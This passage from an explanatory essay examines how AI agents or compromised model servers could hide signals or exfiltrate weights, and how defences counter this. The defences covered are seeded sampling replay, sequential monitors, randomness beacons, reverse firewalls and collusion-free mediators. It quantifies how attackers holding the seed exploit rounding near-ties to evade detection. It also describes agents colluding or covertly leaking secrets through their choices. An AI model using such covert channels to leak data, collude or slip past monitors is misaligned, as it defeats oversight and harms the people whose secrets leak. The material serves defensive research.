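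H(C | list, R) = 0, and therefore I(S; C | list, R) = 0

The list and the number together determine the schedule C, so nothing is left over that could reveal the secret S.

This holds only if the list is final before the number appears. An agent that could reorder the list at 7:46 could move any schedule into fifth place. The company should also set the order, for example alphabetical. Eight schedules can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so an agent free to choose the order could send 15.3 bits, about five times as much as by choosing a single schedule.

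Nobody involved must know the number in advance either, or the agent could prepare a list with its preferred schedule in the winning position. Kelsey and colleagues make the same point about factory inspections. A producer who can foresee which items the inspector will test can fake all the others, and an inspector who can control the sample can find as many or as few faults as they like. Users of a beacon have to trust its operator to some extent, because they can't see whether the operator looks at the numbers before releasing them. They can reduce this risk by combining several beacons. In the NIST design, each entry contains a hash of a random value that will go into the next one, so every operator has to settle on its value before seeing the others'. The combined number is then trustworthy even if only one of the beacons is honest.

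Redoing the draw would also defeat the purpose. Suppose the agent wants one of schedules 5 to 8 if the warehouse is closing and one of schedules 1 to 4 otherwise, and it can secretly discard up to two results. It will get what it wants seven times out of eight, and the published schedule will reveal 0.46 bits about the closure, even though every number came from an honest beacon. The company therefore has to name the exact minute beforehand and say what it will do if the beacon is down at 7:45, such as using the next number that appears.

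The signatures and the chain of hashes let anyone confirm the draw, even years later. Kelsey and colleagues designed the chain with shortcuts, so that linking two entries published 50 years apart takes fewer than 200 intermediate entries.

The beacon determines only which entry on the list the company publishes. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, when to submit it and whether to act at all, and if an agent makes those decisions, the client's file could influence them. A beacon also doesn't prevent agents from coordinating, since the two rival bidding agents could use its number as their coin toss.

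### Replaying a language model

The company can't list every email its agent might write and pick one at random. But a language model already makes a random draw for each token it writes, and the software computes the random numbers for these draws from a starting number called the seed. An operator who commits to a seed before the run determines every draw in it.

One common method works as follows. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 of being "Abbey", 0.3 of being "Mill" and 0.2 of being "Station". The software lays these out along a line, with "Abbey" from 0 to 0.5, "Mill" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "Station" from 0.8 to 1. If the seed yields the number 0.62, the next word is "Mill". A server that outputs "Abbey" instead has departed from the procedure, even though "Abbey" was the most likely word. (Another popular method adds a random amount to each token's score and takes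 the highest total. There too, the seed determines the result.)

To check a text, an auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and seed, along with the finished text. At each position, the copy computes which token the seed prescribes after the server's preceding tokens, and the auditor compares that token with the one the server sent. One mismatch therefore doesn't invalidate later comparisons. The copy can also process all positions at once, which Rinberg and colleagues say is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the text.

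Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested this method on three open models. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A cryptographic proof would offer a stronger guarantee than a replay, but one system cited in *DiFR* took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model.

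Knowing the seed helps the checker a great deal. Without it, a checker can measure how surprising a text is to the model on average, but very many texts have a normal average. Karvonen and colleagues ran cheaper, compressed versions of a model and adjusted their randomness until the average matched the original. The test without the seed then did little better than chance, while the replay still detected the substitution. On the two smaller models, the replay also detected a server's use of the wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens.

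Replay also detects faults unrelated to security. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' output for weeks before anyone noticed. An operator might therefore find replay worth running even if it thinks hidden signals are unlikely.

The method requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a delivery company that rents a closed model has to rely on the supplier to do the replay. For an agent, the auditor also needs a complete record of the emails, web pages and tool results the agent read, because the copy must receive exactly the same input.

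### Rounding errors

Honest servers also produce mismatches, so the auditor can't simply reject every text that has one. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

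These differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when a draw lands almost exactly on a boundary. If the seed yields 0.7999999 and the boundary is 0.8, the next word should be "Mill". A rounding error that moves the boundary to 0.7999998 changes the word to "Station", and the rest of the text may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness switched off and produced 80 different texts.

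To find where such differences arise, Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and mapped how the responses diverged. About 95% of the points on this map had only one next token, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran a Llama model on their own hardware under controlled conditions, 99.8% of points had only one.

A dishonest server can exploit these near-ties by choosing whichever token suits it, since the auditor can't tell the choice from a rounding error. Special software can make results exactly repeatable on fixed hardware, and the auditor could then insist on a perfect match. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many providers to keep using a mix of chips and programs, so auditors will have to tolerate some mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing the server's freedom to choose with a tie-break rule. When several tokens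 are acceptable, the server could take the first in alphabetical order.

### Stealing a model through its own answers

Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and wants to steal the weights by hiding them in ordinary responses to users. The provider can't block this route completely, because its business depends on sending responses. In the proposed defence, the provider keeps a secure log of every prompt, response and seed, and a separate trusted server replays a random sample. The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of responses contained stolen data, 460 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, as long as the attacker couldn't predict which responses the provider would check.

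The main theorem limits how much information an attacker can steal without being detected. Such an attacker can send only responses that the replay would accept, so if there are M of these, choosing among them conveys at most log2 M bits. The theorem holds even if the attacker and the receiver both know the seed.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the defence reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5% of the maximum. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

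How many false alarms this would cause is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 10^-2 (1%) in their abstract, but as 10^-2 % (one in 10,000) in their list of contributions. The rate applies to individual tokens, so 500-token responses would average five false alarms each at the higher rate, and one in every 20 responses at the lower rate. The lower rate is probably the intended one, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent.

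A limit that protects a terabyte of weights does little to protect a small secret. The researchers take the maximum to be about 16 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. A 500-token response could therefore carry 40 bits, far more than the one bit needed to reveal the warehouse closure. They also derive a stricter limit for cases where the receiver doesn't know the seed and the attacker can't search through many possible responses. If 2% of positions leave a choice between two tokens, this limit is around 0.02 bits per token, or ten bits for the same response, which is still enough to reveal the closure.

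All these limits assume that the attacker can't choose the seed or restart the model until a convenient seed comes up. Otherwise the attacker could send a signal through the choice of seed while every token still matched the replay. The company's draw from eight schedules fails in the same way if the agent can discard results.

### Attackers with and without the seed

A patient attacker may change so few tokens that no single response looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that adds up evidence across many responses. For each response, it checks whether any token differs from the replay and how close the prescribed token was to a tie with the next-best token. A mismatch at a near-tie counts for little, because rounding could easily have caused it.

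The monitor works much like the sequential test the delivery company could run on its schedules. Its score rises when mismatches occur more often than they did on an honest server, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% no matter how long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and equipment stay the same as during calibration. The operator also has to be sure that the server was honest during calibration.

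The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on four models. One kind could see the model's probabilities but not the seed, so it couldn't tell which tokens the replay would prescribe. The monitor caught this attacker in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

An attacker who has the seed can predict the replay and make changes only where rounding could have caused them. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker within 250 responses, with columns for the approximate amount of hidden information per token.

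| Model | 0.007 to 0.010 bits | 0.017 to 0.026 bits | 0.030 to 0.047 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker did best on the two models where honest servers produced the most mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of their network for different tokens, and a rounding error may change which parts the model uses. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

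On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest rate in the table amounts to about 8.5 bits per response. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly a trillion responses to steal a terabyte of weights, which is too slow to be practical. But in the 250 responses of the test, the attacker could have sent about 2,100 bits without detection, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their monitor doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

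They also tried a simpler alarm that went off at the first token classed as "dangerous" under Rinberg and colleagues' categories of "safe", "suspicious" and "dangerous". It missed the attacker without the seed every time, because the attack's tokens counted only as suspicious. It also went off on nearly all honest traffic. Even if only one in 10,000 honest tokens were classed as dangerous, 250 responses of about 280 tokens each would contain about seven. Rinberg and colleagues had left it to operators to decide how to combine the results for many tokens, so the failure concerns only one simple way of using their categories. But it shows that an operator also has to watch how often suspicious tokens appear.

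The contrast between the two attackers is a good reason to keep the seed off any server that an attacker might take over. A beacon's number can't serve as the seed by itself, since everyone can read it. The operator could publish a hash of a secret seed before the run, have a separate machine do the sampling, and show the seed to the auditor afterwards. The auditor would have the same assurance that nobody changed the seed, but the attacker wouldn't have the seed while the model was writing.

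### When the model itself is the source of the signal

Replay checks whether a server sampled correctly from the model's probabilities, but not whether those probabilities depend on something private. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same applies to any other secret a model has learned to reveal.

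Suppose training has left the delivery agent with a 90% chance of starting the round in Abbey Road if the client's file shows that the warehouse is closing, and a 10% chance otherwise. The trusted copy has the same weights and reads the same file, so it computes the same probabilities. With the same seed, it also picks the same starting street, and the auditor finds a match. The same happens whether someone trained this tendency into the agent or it arose by accident.

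Publishing the seed would make this leak worse. If closing and keeping the warehouse are equally likely, a competitor who knows the agent's habit but not the seed learns 0.53 bits from the first street on the schedule. Suppose the competitor also knows the seed, which yields the number 0.62. Numbers from 0 to 0.9 put Abbey Road first if the warehouse is closing, but only numbers from 0 to 0.1 do if it isn't, so the first street reveals whether it is closing. The same is true for any number between 0.1 and 0.9, which raises the average leak to 0.8 bits. The beacon's draw from a fixed list doesn't have this problem, because the file doesn't affect the probability of any entry.

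A committed seed helps the company test for such a habit. If the company runs the trusted copy twice with the same seed and the same parcels, and changes only the file, chance cannot explain a difference in the choice, although a rounding error occasionally might. In the Abbey Road example, four seeds out of five would expose the habit. A difference shows that the file affected the choice, but not that an outsider without the seed could learn anything from the choice. To test that, the company would still have to repeat the comparison with many seeds and see whether the file changes the probability of each choice.

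## Rerandomising outputs before anyone reads them

Replaying a model's run doesn't remove the model's own habits, because the trusted copy has them too. The delivery company could instead let its agent pick any of the eight schedules, then replace that schedule with a random one that does the same job before anyone outside sees it. Cryptographers call this rerandomisation. If the replacement doesn't depend on the agent's pick, the pick can't carry a message, and nobody has to work out whether the agent was sending one. This works very well for some encrypted messages, but it is harder to do with schedules and emails.

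### Desmedt's active warden

The warden in the prisoners' problem reads each message and either passes it on or stops it. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed an "active warden" who also changes the numbers that prove who wrote the message, while keeping the proof valid.

In this scheme, the receiver gets the readable message and then tests the sender with random questions that only the holder of a secret key can answer reliably. Each round passes through the warden:

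1. The sender picks a number t, which should be random, and sends a value X computed from it.
2. The warden picks a truly random number t′, computes X′ from it in the same way, and passes on X × X′.
3. The receiver sends a question, which is a string of random bits.
4. The sender answers with Y, which is t multiplied by a number that depends on the question and the secret key.
5. The warden checks Y and passes on t′ × Y.

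The receiver's check still works because the warden applied its number, t′, to both values. A dishonest sender can encode a message in t, but the receiver sees only values based on t × t′, which is random whatever t was.

The receiver could also signal to the sender through the questions, so the warden flips randomly chosen bits of each question before passing it on. The warden has to commit to which bits to flip before seeing the question. Otherwise the warden could steer the questions and pass off a forged message as the sender's.

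The warden never holds the sender's key, so the prisoners don't have to trust the warden. Only those who fear a leak do, and they only have to trust that the warden won't help set up a hidden channel. Desmedt suggested that a host country could act as warden for a foreign treaty-monitoring post, or for an international bank that local law forbids from encrypting its messages. A version with two wardens would suit two countries that distrust each other.

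A sender can still leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, which forces the warden to stop the exchange, because the receiver learns that it stopped. Desmedt didn't count this as a subliminal bit, since the warden sees it too and can punish the sender. The threat of punishment may deter a spy at a monitoring post, but it wouldn't help the furniture maker, whose whole secret is one bit long.

### The reverse firewall

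*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) applied the idea to computers that someone may have tampered with. A reverse firewall alters the messages a machine sends and receives to protect the owner from the machine, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the machine from the outside world. The reverse firewall has access only to those messages and public information, and holds none of the owner's secrets.

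First, an honest machine must still work with the firewall in place, even if the owner puts several in a row. Second, any security the protocol guarantees when the machine is honest must still hold when an attacker has replaced the machine's software. Third, the machine must not be able to leak anything through the firewall.

The last requirement can be defined precisely as a game. An attacker designs a corrupted machine, and a coin toss decides whether that machine or an honest one goes behind the firewall. The attacker sees the firewall's output and guesses which machine is behind it. The firewall meets the requirement if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. The attacker then can't tell whether the corruption succeeded, let alone read any secrets.

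Some protocols can meet the second requirement but not the third. In a commitment scheme, a sender fixes a value and reveals it later. A firewall can keep the value secret until the sender reveals it. But Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can stop the sender from leaking information to the receiver, because the scheme is meant to give the receiver a value that the sender chose. The same problem arises with AI agents.

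### One ciphertext, step by step

The simplest firewall rerandomises a ciphertext (an encrypted message). ElGamal's encryption system, which is related to the signature scheme that Simmons examined, allows this. A version with small numbers shows how.

All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. The public starting number is g = 2, whose powers repeat after 11 steps, so there are 11 numbers to work with. The receiver picks a secret number, x = 4, and publishes h = g^x = 16. The sender's machine has to send m = 9.

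1. The machine picks a number r from 0 to 10, say 3. It computes g^r = 8 and h^r × m = 2 × 9 = 18, and sends the pair (8, 18).
2. The firewall picks its own random number r′ from 0 to 10, say 5. It multiplies the first number by g^5 = 9 and the second by h^5 = 6. The products are 72 and 108, which leave remainders of 3 and 16, so it passes on (3, 16).
3. The receiver raises 3 to the secret power 4, which gives 12, and divides 16 by 12. The answer is 9, because 12 × 9 = 108 and 108 leaves a remainder of 16.

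In symbols, the firewall has made this change:

(g^r, h^r × m) → (g^(r+r′), h^(r+r′) × m)

The message is the same, but the random number behind it is now r + r′, counted in a cycle of 11. The machine chose 3 and the firewall drew 5, making the total 8. Had the machine chosen 7, the firewall would have reached 8 by drawing 1. For any r, exactly one draw gives each total, so each of the 11 possible ciphertexts of 9 has a probability of 1/11 whatever the machine chose. The choice of r could have carried up to log2 11 bits, or about 3.5, but now carries none.

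The firewall needed only g and h, which are public, and the message, 9, stayed hidden from it. It also didn't have to list the 11 ciphertexts. Real systems have far too many to list, but multiplying once by a random factor still picks one uniformly at random.

A corrupted machine might encrypt a different message. The receiver would then read the wrong message, but an eavesdropper would learn nothing if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. Under this assumption, nobody given only g, g^x and g^y can feasibly tell g^(xy) from a random number. It fails for numbers as small as these, since anyone can find x by trying 11 values, but cryptographers believe it holds for suitable large ones.

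### The general result and its conditions

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz prove that any protocol can be converted into one that does the same job and lets every party use a firewall that blocks all leaks to eavesdroppers. Each party first publishes an ElGamal key, then encrypts every message it sends. The firewalls rerandomise the keys and ciphertexts, and replace anything malformed with a random pair of numbers. A party that notices a problem sends encrypted error messages until the protocol ends, because stopping would be visible. The conversion adds at most one broadcast message per party.

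The result depends on the Diffie-Hellman assumption. It also leaves out timing, so a real firewall would have to forward each message after a fixed delay. The method may not work alongside protections that require the firewall to inspect messages, because the firewall can't read them once they are encrypted, and even testing whether a message equals a particular value becomes infeasible.

The result covers only eavesdroppers, which is its most serious limitation for the delivery company. The competitor who visits the company's website reads the schedule in the form the company published, as any driver or client does, rather than intercepting an encrypted message.

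Rerandomising whole messages is slow, even when the scheme only has to resist eavesdroppers, because it requires public-key encryption, which takes much longer than symmetric encryption. Ordinary systems encrypt a long text with a fresh symmetric key and use public-key encryption only for that key. Dodis and colleagues found that this shortcut fails behind a reverse firewall. The firewall can rerandomise the encryption of the key, but the machine still chose the key and may have chosen one that the attacker knows. A symmetric system that let the firewall change the key would amount to public-key encryption, so it would be no faster.

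One solution is for the two machines to create the key together. In the best-known method, the machine that replies second can compute the key before it answers, so it can retry until it gets a suitable one, much as a dishonest agent could discard a beacon's results. Making that machine commit to its contribution first prevents this. The strongest version takes four rounds and also resists attackers who alter messages. It uses unique signatures so that the signatures themselves don't become a hidden channel.

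### Secure messaging in 2025

*Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applies reverse firewalls to the kind of messaging people use on their phones. It builds on the Signal protocol, which renews its keys during a conversation to limit the harm from a stolen key. A firewall has to alter the messages that establish these keys, but the protocol should still detect an attacker who alters them. The researchers designed a form of key agreement that continues through the conversation and detects hostile tampering, and they proved that it remains secure behind a firewall. They also adapted the exchange that Signal users rely on to set up their first shared key.

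They describe the result as the first secure messaging protocol that withstands this kind of corruption, with only a constant overhead compared with Signal. The firewall shares no secrets with the users. In exchange, the guarantee covers only corruption that leaves the protocol working, so it would not cover a phone that sent its owner's files instead of the next protocol message. Signal lacks this protection, so users would have to adopt the new protocol. The recipient can also still read whatever text a corrupted phone sends.

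*Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (Duverger, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) sets a weaker requirement for firewalls. They must restore a particular property that the corruption removed, such as the secrecy of the key, but they don't have to prevent every leak. This is a sensible goal for designers who can't guarantee that nothing leaks.

### Playing poker without a dealer

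Hidden channels can also help dishonest players coordinate. Cryptographic protocols let people play poker over a network without a trusted dealer, and nobody learns more than the rules allow. But most of these protocols assume that cheats can already talk to each other, and the protocols' random messages can give cheats a channel they didn't otherwise have.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) sets a stricter standard, which requires that players be able to conspire no better than if each sat alone in a sealed room and communicated only with an honest dealer. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand and exchange information afterwards.

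The protocol has two stages. Before the cards are dealt, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They can signal to each other at this stage, but only things they could have arranged before the game. Once play begins, the other players will accept only one message for each move, and they can check it without seeing the sender's secrets. This second stage is a strict form of canonicalisation. It removes the choices that would carry hidden messages, which observers can't detect.

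The first stage needs physical envelopes. If two cheats fix all their "random" numbers together in advance and every later message is public, each can work out everything the other learns, as if they were one player. A sealed envelope from an honest player prevents this by giving one cheat a number that the other can't know.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that some private channel of this kind is necessary in general. The game must also be finite and its moves public. Ordinary poker qualifies because everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. If the other players saw only how many cards the player exchanged, no such protocol would exist.

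### Replacing envelopes with a mediator

Envelopes don't suit computers, so Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008), in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, send every message through a mediator that rerandomises it. This adds randomness rather than removing the randomness in which players could hide messages. They built two basic tools this way, and Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2009), in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, extended the method to any joint computation.

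In the 2009 protocol, a player and the mediator jointly compute the player's next message, but only the mediator receives it. The mediator then sends each of the other players a separate commitment to the message, made with fresh random numbers. The players can complete the computation without seeing one another's messages. The paper compares the mediator to the auctioneer in a sale held by an Israeli health fund. The fund had searched the bidders for phones, and the auctioneer walked between separate rooms to collect the insurance companies' bids.

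Quitting is harder to deal with. In the 2008 version, a player could signal by choosing when to quit, which conveys about log2 r bits in a protocol of r rounds, or six bits in 64 rounds. The 2008 paper conjectured that this leak was unavoidable, but the 2009 protocol reduces it to one bit. After a player quits, the mediator sends dummy commitments, so the other players notice nothing until the end, when they learn only that someone quit.

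A dishonest mediator can carry messages between cheating players, so the protection against collusion disappears. The mediator still can't read honest players' secrets or falsify the result, but these usual protections require either that the players have reliable copies of one another's public keys or that the mediator distributes the keys honestly. Otherwise, a dishonest mediator could split the players into groups that unknowingly run separate computations.

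A protocol that prevents collusion when players have no other contact may still help them collude if they have an outside channel. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) constructs such a protocol, in which two players who can exchange a short code can use the mediator to pass twice as many bits. The paper therefore proposes a stronger standard, under which the protocol adds nothing to any outside channel the players already have. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) meets this standard with public broadcasts and trusted hardware, but only if nobody quits, so it adds penalties to make quitting unprofitable.

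Coded bids in the US spectrum auctions partly motivated research on collusion-free protocols, but these protocols would not have stopped them. A collusion-free protocol prevents players from using its own messages to conspire and does not restrict the moves of the game. A bid that ends in Toledo's market number is a move, so the protocol would deliver it unchanged. Similarly, if two AI agents bid for delivery contracts, a mediator could remove hidden signals from the messages that run the auction, but the auction's rules would have to limit what the bids can convey.

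### What carries over to AI agents

An ElGamal ciphertext has an exact set of equivalents and a simple rule for drawing one of them at random, but very little of what an AI agent produces has either.

Some details of an output can be rerandomised as well as a ciphertext can. If the order of ten deliveries in a list makes no difference, a small program can shuffle them so that every order is equally likely, whatever order the agent used. The program doesn't need to list the possible orders to do this. Shuffling stops the agent from signalling through the order as completely as a sorting rule would.

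A paragraph cannot be rerandomised, because nobody can say exactly which other paragraphs do the same job. It can be paraphrased, but a paraphrase starts from the agent's own version, so it can preserve whatever the agent chose to emphasise. Similarly, a firewall that refreshes the encryption around a key leaves the key itself unchanged. This limit fits Tailor's finding that paraphrasing removed only a small part of the signal.

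Emails also face the same obstacle as commitment schemes. If an email is meant to tell a colleague something the agent decided, an intermediary can't make the content independent of that decision without defeating the email's purpose. The intermediary can only rerandomise what the colleague doesn't need.

An inspector may need to know only that a lawful round exists for tomorrow. The agent could give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid schedule, without showing which one. Such proofs contain random choices that could carry a signal, but an intermediary can often rerandomise them. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz cite results by Burmester and colleagues showing that this is possible for a very wide class of problems, including any whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The inspector would then learn only that the agent has a valid schedule, though the drivers would still need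 the schedule itself.

### Redrawing the eight schedules

For the schedule itself, the company could put a small program between the agent and the website. The program has the data on parcels, delivery windows and drivers' hours, but not the client's file. When the agent submits schedule 5, the program discards that choice, draws one of the eight schedules at random and publishes it. As with the beacon's draw, a reader then learns nothing about the closure.

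Rerandomising removes the whole signal only if the program can draw from the whole set of compliant outputs. Suppose it can't list the eight schedules and can make only one safe change, which turns schedule 1 into 2, 3 into 4, 5 into 6 and 7 into 8, or the reverse. If the agent submits schedule 5, the program publishes 5 or 6 with equal probability. A reader can tell that the agent picked 5 or 6, but not which. There are four such pairs, so log2 4 = 2 of the original three bits get through. In general, if the program can mix outputs only within K separate groups, the choice among the groups can still carry log2 K bits.

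The schedules must also be equally good. A redraw among all eight wastes a few cents on most evenings, which the company may accept. It would be harder to accept if schedule 8 cost $60 more, or if the agent had chosen schedule 5 because a client had asked for an early delivery and the request wasn't in the program's rules. The redraw would then violate the requirement that an honest machine must still work. The company can drop schedule 8 from the draw and add the client's request to the rules, but only if it knows about both.

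Rerandomising is most useful when producing one good output takes skill but varying it is easy. The ElGamal firewall, for example, can vary a ciphertext without being able to read it. Scheduling is a weaker case, because a program that can list all the valid schedules has done most of the agent's work, and the company may not need the agent any more. Rerandomising suits the medical agent better. Deciding that a patient needs a cardiologist takes judgement, but a simple program can then pick one from a list of three equally suitable cardiologists. The program needs to know the specialty, but not the patient's history of depression.

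### Trusting the intermediary

Dodis and colleagues argue that users don't need to trust a reverse firewall any more than they trust the communication channel. A corrupt firewall attached to an honest machine is just another attacker on the line, which the protocol already has to withstand. If the machine is corrupt, an honest firewall protects the user. The protection fails only when both are corrupt, and a user who fears that can add more firewalls, since one honest firewall is enough.

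Much of this holds for the company's program. A corrupt program that has never seen the client's file can't reveal anything about the warehouse unless the agent sends it information. If the agent is also corrupt, it can send up to three bits through its choice of schedule, and the program can pass them on. Running two programs from different suppliers in sequence would prevent this if either one is honest. An honest first program hides the agent's choice from the second, and an honest second program replaces whatever the first one chose.

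Other parts of the argument don't apply to a program that redraws schedules. The program has to read the schedules, whereas the ElGamal firewall can't read the messages it alters. That is harmless for a schedule that will be posted on a public website, but an intermediary that reworded private emails would be one more party that could leak them. A corrupt program could also publish a schedule that breaks the rules, so the company should check the schedule both before and after the redraw.

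Using a second language model as the intermediary would weaken the protection further. If it runs on the same underlying model as the agent, the two may share tendencies, and its choices may depend on its input in ways nobody has specified. A short program with a good source of random numbers is much easier to check.

The company's clients might still wonder whether the program draws at random. If the program committed to its list and then used the randomness beacon to pick from it, an auditor could confirm the draw. The list would also come from a program that has never read the client's file.
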